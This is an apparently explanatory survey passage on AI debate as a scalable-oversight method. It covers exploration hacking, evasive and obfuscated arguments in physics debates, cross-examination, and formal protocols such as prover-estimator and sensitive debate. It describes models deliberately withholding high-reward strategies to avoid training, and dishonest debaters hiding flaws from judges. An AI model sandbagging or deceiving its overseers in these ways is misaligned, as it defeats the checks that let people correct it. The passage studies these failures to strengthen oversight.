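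The developer then needs the exploration guarantees mentioned earlier. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might withhold good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. The paper suggests freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't avoiding better strategies. The paper also suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and measuring how much reward the best one earns. It calls the lack of a robust guarantee a major gap.

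The judge's errors must be small as well. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, because the debaters can learn to exploit them. A developer who uses an AI model to imitate human judges has to limit both the errors people make and the errors the model makes in imitating them. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide some evidence about people's errors, but that evidence might not apply to questions whose answers are unknown. Nobody knows how low the error has to be.

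The protocol must also prevent a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaws are hidden. Because models may behave differently once in use, developers must keep using debate to assess every answer after deployment and retrain the models regularly. This approach is adequate only where a few mistakes can't do much damage.

The exploration condition conflicts with Demski's argument. Demski hopes that training will settle into honesty and that the model will never discover the good lies elsewhere. In the safety case, a developer who found good lies that the model had missed would have to conclude that training had failed, since those lies would have earned high rewards. Thorough exploration makes both players better at searching, so it raises *r* along with *d*. The paper acknowledges that exploration is much less useful when the reward is unreliable, and more of it may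 not improve the outcome.

The safety case therefore can't rely on training failing to find lies. It needs the system to be mostly correct in every approximate global equilibrium, which is closer to Shah's position. But it requires a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits on computation, rather than for perfect players. A lie that no search within those limits could find would do no harm in such a game.

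This suggests a stronger form of the difficulty assumption that thorough exploration wouldn't overturn. Every model the developer could afford to train, not just the current one, would have to be unable to find convincing lies. The developer would then need to recheck the assumption whenever computing power or training methods improved.

### More lies than truths

Another commenter doubted that lies are harder to find. There may be fewer truths than lies, which would leave the liar "freer to optimise", and explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. The commenter's example was a street debate about whether the universe can be explained without God. The commenter thought a full answer requires a technical account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, but passers-by hear a series of short, plausible remarks from both sides.

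The commenter then imagined a student with a popular-science understanding of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. Two superintelligent systems offer to tutor the student. One wants the student to do well and the other wants them to fail, but the student doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected the student to fail, because a few well-chosen half-truths would be enough to confuse someone whose understanding is fragile.

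The commenter thought that people's success at exposing nonsense in ordinary life was poor evidence about debate. Far fewer clever people try to produce falsehoods than try to understand the world, and people can often see through the falsehoods that other people are clever enough to invent. In a debate, the dishonest debater would be as intelligent as the honest one, and the judge would be weaker than both.

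The outcome depends on how often a search finds a lie that works, so having more lies to choose from doesn't necessarily favor the liar. Suppose players consider several candidate replies before each turn, and one false candidate in a hundred would convince the judge, compared with one true candidate in ten. With ten candidates per turn, *r* is about 0.1 and *d* about 0.65, and the liar loses 96 percent of unlimited debates. Increasing the search to a hundred candidates helps the honest player, because although *r* rises to 0.63, *d* rises to almost 1 and the liar loses more than 99.9 percent.

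With a thousand candidates, the honest player is still far ahead if the debate can go on indefinitely. But the liar now fails only about once in 23,000 replies, so virtually every debate of practical length will end with both players still talking, and the result will depend on who speaks last. The difference in difficulty remains, but it causes too few failures per debate to affect the result.

The commenter's objection is more damaging if some lies have no refutation that the judge can follow, because extra search then can't bring *d* up to 1. Suppose one lie in twenty needs an explanation that is too long or too technical for the judge, so *d* can't rise above 0.95, while a thousand candidates per turn raise *r* almost to 1. The liar then loses fewer than one unlimited debate in a thousand. Extending the debate hurts the honest player, who eventually meets a lie it can't answer.

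Demski would reject this last case, since he assumes that every bad argument has a defeater. But he assumes only that a good explanation exists, and the calculation depends on whether the honest player can find it and the judge can follow it. One commenter made nearly this point against him, arguing that even if someone can describe a flaw in simple terms, the judge must also see that the description fits the argument in question.

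### Whether anyone could become confident in it

The difficulty assumption is in one respect easier to test than the existence assumption, because a researcher can count how often a given model finds a convincing lie, but nobody can search all possible strings of text for one. The researcher has to know which statements are sound to make this count, so it is possible only on questions with known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them.

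The failures that matter may also be rare. If an honest player fails once in a thousand replies, a researcher needs about 100,000 replies to observe a hundred failures. Even then, the researcher learns only the average failure rate, while a liar cares about the topics where failures are most common. The next model, with more training and a wider search, will have a different *r* and *d*, so the earlier measurements won't show whether the gap between them has grown or closed.

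Demski didn't claim to have overcome these difficulties. He concluded that the case for honest debate, when restated in terms of training, rests on assumptions that would be hard to become confident in. Making the argument explicit somewhat lowered his trust in debate.

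## Rules that force an argument to end, and the hidden flaws that remain

A designer can write rules that narrow every dispute until the judge can check what is left, rather than assume that a liar will run out of replies. Beth Barnes and colleagues developed such rules at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI debaters. As Barnes later explained in an interview with Filan (2021), one debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed claim at the end of a branch. If the search ends at a sound claim, the judge can trust the whole tree after seeing a single path through it, but only if the searcher would have found a flaw had there been one.

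### Evasion in the physics debates

Barnes and colleagues needed questions that the debaters understood much better than the judge. They chose puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require a grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means available. The researchers wanted honesty to win reliably, with judges choosing correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

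The early debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. A debater who can dodge questions this way doesn't need an endless supply of lies, because the debate never gets to the weak part of their case.

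### Fixed claims and a limit on depth

The remedy was a fixed format, now usually called structured debate. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. Each then writes objections to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate stops when no challenged objection remains or when it reaches a preset number of rounds, the depth limit. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

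Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a false claim that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To defend it, the liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. To defend that, the liar says two of those are from 6 to 10. The judge needs to check only those five numbers to see that 7 is the only prime among them.

The 2019 rules left open who chooses the objection to pursue, and the researchers cautiously let the dishonest debater choose. A later version picked at random between the debaters' choices. The dishonest debater could then keep returning to the same question. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a little of their score to choose.

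A liar can also make claims that are all true but don't support the answer, which leaves the honest debater with no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which overall answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can move the debate to that question and explain why the inference fails. They also had judges compare answers instead of ruling on whether a claim was true, since people can argue at length about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or merely odd.

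### Questioning a saved copy

Short, fixed claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't, so nothing spills. If it includes the trapped air, an increase in its displacement would make water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning was safer at each point, and the honest debater struggled to explain the switch in so few words.

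Cross-examination is meant to stop this. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it has to answer whether "the iceberg" includes the air without information about which part of the argument is under attack. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The 2019 rules allow a debater to ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote.

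A person can't be saved and copied partway through a debate, so the experiments needed substitutes for a saved copy. In one, the debaters went back to an earlier round if an answer surprised the opponent. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the same question, which could expose a liar whose story had changed.

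Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical cases, though they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave cross-examination as one reason not to judge the method by political debates, since nobody can question an earlier copy of a politician.

### Answers with short trees and answers with endless ones

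In the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objected to an analysis of these rules. The analysis argued only that the debaters would give an answer that no other answer could beat after *D* rounds. Demski pointed out that debaters could meet this standard for every *D* without being honest, by using argument trees that never end.

One of the researchers behind the rules replied that this matters only when no answer has a tree shallower than *D*, because an answer with such a tree will beat every answer that needs a deeper one. Suppose the limit is ten rounds and the longest branch supporting the true answer has six levels. A dispute over the true answer will reach a claim that the judge can check, while a dispute over the endless case for 2 + 2 = 5 will reach the limit at 2 + 12 = 15, which the liar would defend with another sum.

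A judge who can add will reject that claim immediately. On a harder subject, the judge may be unable to assess the last claim. The reply then works only if the judge counts the missing support against the liar, because a judge who prefers the more plausible last claim could still choose the wrong side. If the judge can assess the last claim or penalizes missing support, the depth limit puts a debater who needs endless support at a disadvantage.

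The researcher acknowledged that debaters may know something for which no argument that people can follow ends within *D* steps. The rules then give them no incentive to be honest about it. Cross-examination could in principle also remove this restriction. Each debater would commit to a complete tree, and the other would name its weakest claim or point to a branch that never ends. For very large trees, however, finding the weakest claim requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

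### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that even under the improved rules, a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is invalid because a few of its steps are false, but it has so many steps that an unguided search is unlikely to find one of the false ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

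But some sound arguments look to the judge like arguments with hidden flaws, because they are also long and a few errors would ruin them. A liar can claim that such an argument contains a mistake somewhere, without knowing where. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one debater says the risk of error is low enough to trust it, and the other says the risk is too high.

No simple rule for the judge solves this. The 2019 framework treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw, so the judge would accept obfuscated arguments. If the judge instead accepted the accusation that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater could make it against any long proof. The honest debater could answer by convincing the judge that a competent opponent would have found any flaw. But that may not be true, or the honest debater may believe it from experience they can't put into an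 argument.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. The debaters disagree about whether it is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). It is composite, and fast tests can show this without finding the factors. The honest debater runs such a test and supports the result with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

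The liar says that the number is prime, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. But RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one below its square root and one above, so the honest debater can name a false claim for any X. The liar can repair the argument by considering only factors up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. The liar then claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies between X and the square root.

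Now exactly one claim is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times. The prime-counting game of 2018 has the same structure, but its honest player can count the primes in each half and so knows which half to examine next.

The liar can likewise say of the honest debater's proof that one of the two claims about the lemma must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. If the debaters keep dividing either argument into smaller steps, they reach a statement that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is always true in the honest proof and almost always true in the liar's argument.

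Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find an error in the proof would then be evidence that there is none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would show very little. They worry more about cases where the two arguments look alike.

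### How to build an obfuscated argument

In their recipe, the debater defends any answer by choosing a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and then defends both parts in the same way. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

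A version in formal logic shows how well a liar can hide the flaw. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement with an even chance of being true. The liar claims A, and also claims that A implies F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the implication is false if A is true, and the first claim is false if A is false. One of the two claims is always false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which.

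To defend A, the liar picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes two further claims:

- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A is true.

If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The liar can split the claim that A implies F in the same way, using a third uncertain statement. That leaves four claims, each with a one-in-four chance of being the one false claim.

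Each further round doubles the number of claims without adding a false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who challenges one at random finds the false one about 0.1 percent of the time. Cross-examination helps little because the liar doesn't know which claim is false either. A saved copy of the liar can answer every question consistently because it has no story to adjust.

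### What the physics trees looked like

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed an obfuscated argument that was indistinguishable from an honest one. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The flaws seemed hard to find without checking every question and answer in the tree. At the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

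For comparison, the researchers also wrote out parts of two honest trees, which were unwieldy too. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. The other tree had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached its end. Its author admitted that the honest debater would probably lose if the debate went to a certain node, because the author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support it. The author would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

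A gap of four percentage points in the probability of each claim matters a great deal in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, each 96 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. A judge who can't tell 96 percent from 100 percent on a single claim therefore can't tell a weak argument from a conclusive one.

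These trees show that people can build such arguments, but not how often they win. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically." The commenter also wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics. Barnes and Christiano found examples in free-form debates too, but it was less clear how much these helped the liar, who had plenty of simpler tricks available.

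The commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious in this way. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may be hard to justify. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another but be unable to prove it to a layperson. A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. A judge also can't require debaters to give the reasoning that first convinced them, because an honest expert may have relied on intuitions and shortcuts that need a separate defence.

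### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The earlier theoretical results were much more hopeful. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. In both cases, the judge sees only a tiny part of an argument far too large to read.

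Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have this, but they hoped that a model's own concepts would guide it to the right part of a huge argument. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are roughly those the debaters could have checked for themselves. A conclusion is in MA if it has a complete proof of manageable length that a fast checker, which may make random choices, can verify.

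Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. One of the researchers agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But this method can't handle arguments too long to write down, which debate was meant to handle.

An argument can still be trustworthy if random checks would reveal that it was wrong. Suppose it has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 44 of them at random. If a single false step is enough to ruin the conclusion, the judge has about a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, the judge has about a 99 percent chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano doubted that many important decisions rest on arguments that are either this robust or short enough to check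 in full.

The result also excludes much ordinary expertise. Experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Barnes and colleagues had to drop a question about the behaviour of slinkies because videos showed clearly what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a similar limit for AI models. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data, and debaters can't check that without going back through the data.

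### How this differs from arguing forever

In Demski's example, the player defending 2 + 2 = 5 says that the opponent's tree must contain an error but that finding it would take too long. A dishonest debater can say the same in an obfuscated debate, but there the honest debater may also have to say it, truthfully. In both cases, the judge keeps checking steps that seem fine and never reaches the one that would settle the debate.

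An obfuscated argument differs in structure from the endless case for 2 + 2 = 5, where every claim is false and rests on another false claim. Nearly every claim in an obfuscated argument is true, and each path ends at something the judge can check. A depth limit therefore doesn't stop such an argument, because it can be wide without being deep. In the logic example, ten levels of splitting produced 1,024 claims.

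Enough computing power would also overcome an obfuscated argument, because a player who could search the whole tree would go straight to the false claim and win. It doesn't help when every statement has a convincing reply, because even a perfect player can't end that argument.

An obfuscated argument lowers *d* because an honest defeater exists but the honest debater can't find it. If the judge accepts vague accusations of error to compensate, *r* rises, because the same accusations work against sound proofs. This can happen even if the judge correctly judges every claim at the end of a branch. Making the judge harder to fool would protect against Demski's "peaceful" delivery routes, but it wouldn't help a debater who doesn't know which claim to show the judge.

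Barnes and Christiano had no fix, but they saw two possible approaches. One was to find methods for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying each case by debate. The other was to restrict debate to a class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find. Later protocols with formal guarantees have mostly taken the second approach.

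## Protocols with proofs that the honest player can win

Theorists of debate define a class of questions precisely and then try to prove that, on those questions, an honest player with modest computing power beats any dishonest one. They treat an answer as the result of a long computation that follows written instructions. Many steps are mechanical, but some call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a sentence in a contract is ambiguous. The theorists model that judgement as a black box that answers anyone's questions without showing how it reached the answers.

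These protocols use two debaters because they treat human judgement as a black box. Cryptographic methods let a weak checker verify a huge computation by questioning a single untrusted system, but they need an exact mathematical description of every step. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, and the main theorems behind these methods are false for computations that consult a black box. Competition between two systems restores much of the checker's ability to verify such computations.

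### Arguments written out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras set two requirements. The honest player should need little more computation than solving the problem directly, and the judge should answer a fixed number of questions no matter how long the computation is.

Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice is honest, every step is right and no objection succeeds. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, even if she has unlimited computing power, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself.

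People don't always agree, so in a fuller version Alice states probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three in four people would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob can stop the debate once, at this step or any other. If he stops it here, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. Otherwise Bob wins. An honest player wins at least 60 percent of such debates against any opponent, so the majority result of 101 debates would be right about 98 percent of the time.

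This guarantee requires that small shifts in people's answers don't add up to a large change in the result. A number *K* sets the limit. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result must shift by less than *K* points. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the computation. Even when *K* is 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million answers with the constants in the published protocol. A practical version would have to use far fewer and couldn't claim the proven error rate.

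Alice must also be able to write out a complete argument that people could, in principle, check from beginning to end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes software, which would have to document its code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, but only by giving up the shortcut that made debate attractive, in which the players expand just the disputed part of a huge argument.

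The judge can decide a debate correctly after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to do so. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and represents the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a trillion gates, the total is 43. For every problem that debate between such players can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But Bob always finds the faulty gate because he has unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address flaws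 that real debaters can't find.

### An opponent who only gives probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol that brings back the shortcut. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. He does not have to point to the false step, which is the requirement that lets an obfuscated argument defeat an opponent. Alice then chooses one sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides a sub-claim directly.

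Alice earns points by predicting Bob's inconsistencies. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 40 percent chance of being true, but his estimates for its sub-claims imply 70 percent. Alice gains in proportion to the 30-point gap if she had said that 40 was too low, and loses the same amount if she had said it was too high. At the last level, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise with each level.

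The RSA-2048 example shows why this helps. Suppose Alice splits the search range into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no prime factor. One claim is false, but neither player knows which, so Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice says that Bob's estimate for one claim is too low, she gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points the other time, so she gains nothing on average. Their shared ignorance now puts Alice at a disadvantage instead of Bob, because she has to show where his estimates are wrong.

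Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice whose argument meets a stability condition earns at least a known minimum on most questions, however powerful Bob is. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average payoff to an amount roughly proportional to how often her answers are right.

"Not much more" is accurate only if Alice uses few sub-claims at a time. The bound on Bob's work contains a factor that grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim, reaching about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run its method of constructing him, because it needs the true answers at every stage. Whether ordinary training finds such a Bob has to be tested by experiment.

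### Stability

Bob can use the same estimates against the truth. Suppose Alice's correct conclusion depends on ten sub-claims, all of them true. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, but that he doesn't know which. Together, his estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false, but each is off by only 10 points, so an honest Alice has no large error to point to.

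The stability condition excludes arguments this sensitive to errors in their sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's probability by up to a small amount changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρ times that amount. In the example, 10-point errors in the sub-claims change the conclusion's probability by 100 points, so ρ is 10. When a conclusion needs only a majority of its sub-claims to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is about 4 regardless of the number of sub-claims.

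Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability "only for usefulness, not safety". When Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still beat her on average if it is false. But Bob may also beat her if it is true, in which case training doesn't reward the correct answer.

The claim is right about payoffs, but safe use also depends on the developer. On questions that have no stable argument, Alice may earn no more for a true answer than for a false one, so training gives her little reason to be honest. The developer can detect this because her average payoff stays below a known threshold, and must then not rely on her answers.

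How much usefulness is lost depends on the subject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that combines many uncertain judgements and fails if one of them is slightly wrong. They suggest having software check the mathematical parts, since proofs often depend on every step, and using debate for the rest.

The original 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed the proof by switching to the current definition. The corrected paper appeared in July 2026 with all three as co-authors.

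### Random checks and a ban on fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found simpler rules for the same class of questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her answer into sub-claims and says which are true. The players agree beforehand how the sub-claims combine into a conclusion, for instance by majority vote. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks a single claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

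In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. People would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. One random check has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding a false claim, and 16 checks find at least one about 99 percent of the time.

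Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. One false claim would overturn the majority, and a random check has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain of finding it. The rules let him win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

To handle other ways of combining sub-claims, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while keeping the weight of any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion at 1 or more. This minimum total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in the stability condition. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. When Alice claims only 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

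Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors are enough to overturn it, so the false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, so Bob picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. He can do this without knowing which sub-claims are false, as long as he understands how the conclusion depends on them.

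Once Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend it, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. Over *D* levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*D*. An honest Alice never loses, so the developer can run the debate many times and reject her answer if she loses even once. This takes roughly ρ^*D* repetitions, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the developer wants to be.

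The table gives the figures for an argument in which every claim depends on 99 others, assuming Bob does no better than his guarantee.

| ρ | Levels | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for 99 percent | Claims at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 in 4 | about 16 | 99 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | about 290 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 | 9.5 billion |
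| 50 | 3 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 | 970,299 |

When ρ is 4, random checking takes far less work than examining every claim at the bottom, but most of that saving disappears when ρ is 50.

The protocol is no more likely to find a single hidden flaw than a random challenge is. In the obfuscated argument from formal logic, both parts of each claim must be true, so ρ is 2, and one debate over ten levels has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the flaw. The protocol does better than random challenges on arguments with redundant support, where a false conclusion requires many errors.

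An honest Alice must be able to find an argument that stays within the limit on ρ at every level, and she must know the right answer to each of its sub-claims. An expert who is rightly confident in a claim but can't break down the reasoning behind it would still lose.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Whatever method a checker uses to choose its questions, there is some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker would probably miss, and the proof places those errors in the argument. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels and the bottom questions are all different, a checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95 percent of the time. This holds even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole argument. The count includes questions that Bob answers himself by predicting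 the judge, so the limit applies to the honest side's total work, and a person may have to answer far fewer questions.

If arguments are this robust, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They prove that a checker can verify a computation using one untrusted system if errors in a small share of the human answers would not change the result. They suggest making the computation this robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority view. However, their method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice work out her sub-claims as the debate proceeds.

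### Why the newer protocol gives training an easier target

Prover-estimator debate uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then constructs a strategy for Bob in response. When training changes Alice, she may learn to spot errors in Bob's estimates and gain from false claims until he adapts, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

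In the newer protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it works for each player whatever the opponent does. Bob's weights depend only on the argument in front of him, so a method that he learns against a clumsy Alice still works against a skilled one. An honest Alice also wins against every Bob. Each player's best strategy therefore stays the same during training, even as the opponent changes. When the rule for combining sub-claims is simple, ordinary software could do Bob's part. Bob then couldn't forget how to expose lies, which was one of the dangers that Irving and colleagues saw in self-play.

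The guarantee also holds for every question. Prover-estimator debate's guarantees are only for good results on average over a set of questions, so Alice could still be reliably wrong about a few of them.

An easier target can still give a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024 when she gives a false answer. In the others she gets the same reward as an honest player, so training may need thousands of debates on one question to distinguish the two.

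### What happens to endless argument

A liar can't prolong a debate under the rules of Li and colleagues. The number of levels is fixed, and the judge settles the claim at the end, so neither player gains by speaking last. Alice also can't hide an error by adding sub-claims, because Bob's chance of exposing her depends on ρ, not on the number of sub-claims. If she adds fragile sub-claims that push ρ over the limit, she loses immediately.

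In Alice's endless argument that 2 + 2 = 5, each claim depends on one other claim, so ρ is 1 and a judge who can add exposes her in every debate.

A dishonest Bob has even fewer options. He can only choose a sub-claim or show that the argument is too sensitive, and anyone can check his calculation, so he can't invent a story about Sally's allergy. Against an honest Alice within the limits, *r* is zero as long as the judge answers correctly at the last step. The theorists still need the existence assumption, but only at that step, where they assume that no argument can mislead the judge.

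### A judge who errs at the last step

All these protocols define the right answer at the bottom of the debate as the one the black box returns. The proofs therefore do not cover a judge who can be misled at that point.

Even rare errors by the judge could make an honest debater lose. Suppose an argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom and the judge is wrong about one in 10,000 of them. An honest Alice would then lose on about 97 claims, and a dishonest Bob who knows where they are can steer the debate to one of them. If the designers had the claim chosen at random instead, Alice would lose about one debate in 10,000, while a liar would lose at least one in 64 when ρ is 4. But a liar loses less often as the number of levels grows, so the judge's error rate has to stay well below 1/ρ^*D*.

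A lottery doesn't stop a dishonest Alice from choosing sub-claims that the judge is likely to get wrong. If the 17 false claims about published papers all involve a flaw that judges overlook, she passes every check, no matter how many times the developer repeats the debate. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among human raters, but it also treats their average answer as correct.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assigns systematic human error to a separate part of the safety argument. A proof about debate addresses whether training leads to the result of the underlying computation. A developer must also show that this computation is safe when it uses real human answers, including systematically wrong ones. Irving warns that if people are systematically biased, the computation may be unsafe whether or not debate training works.

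Some of the questions developers most want to settle are of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research on AI safety contains many tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also doubt that debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence, meaning pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong together. If 20 of Alice's 66 supporting papers use the same faulty data set, her argument appears to have a ρ of about 4, but one mistake the judge overlooks is enough to make its conclusion false.

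## What scoring rules can and cannot do

The protocols with proofs restrict what the players may say. A designer can instead leave that unrestricted and change the score for each statement. Demski tried this in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, choosing payoffs meant to make a beaten player concede instead of lying.

### One lie under different payoffs

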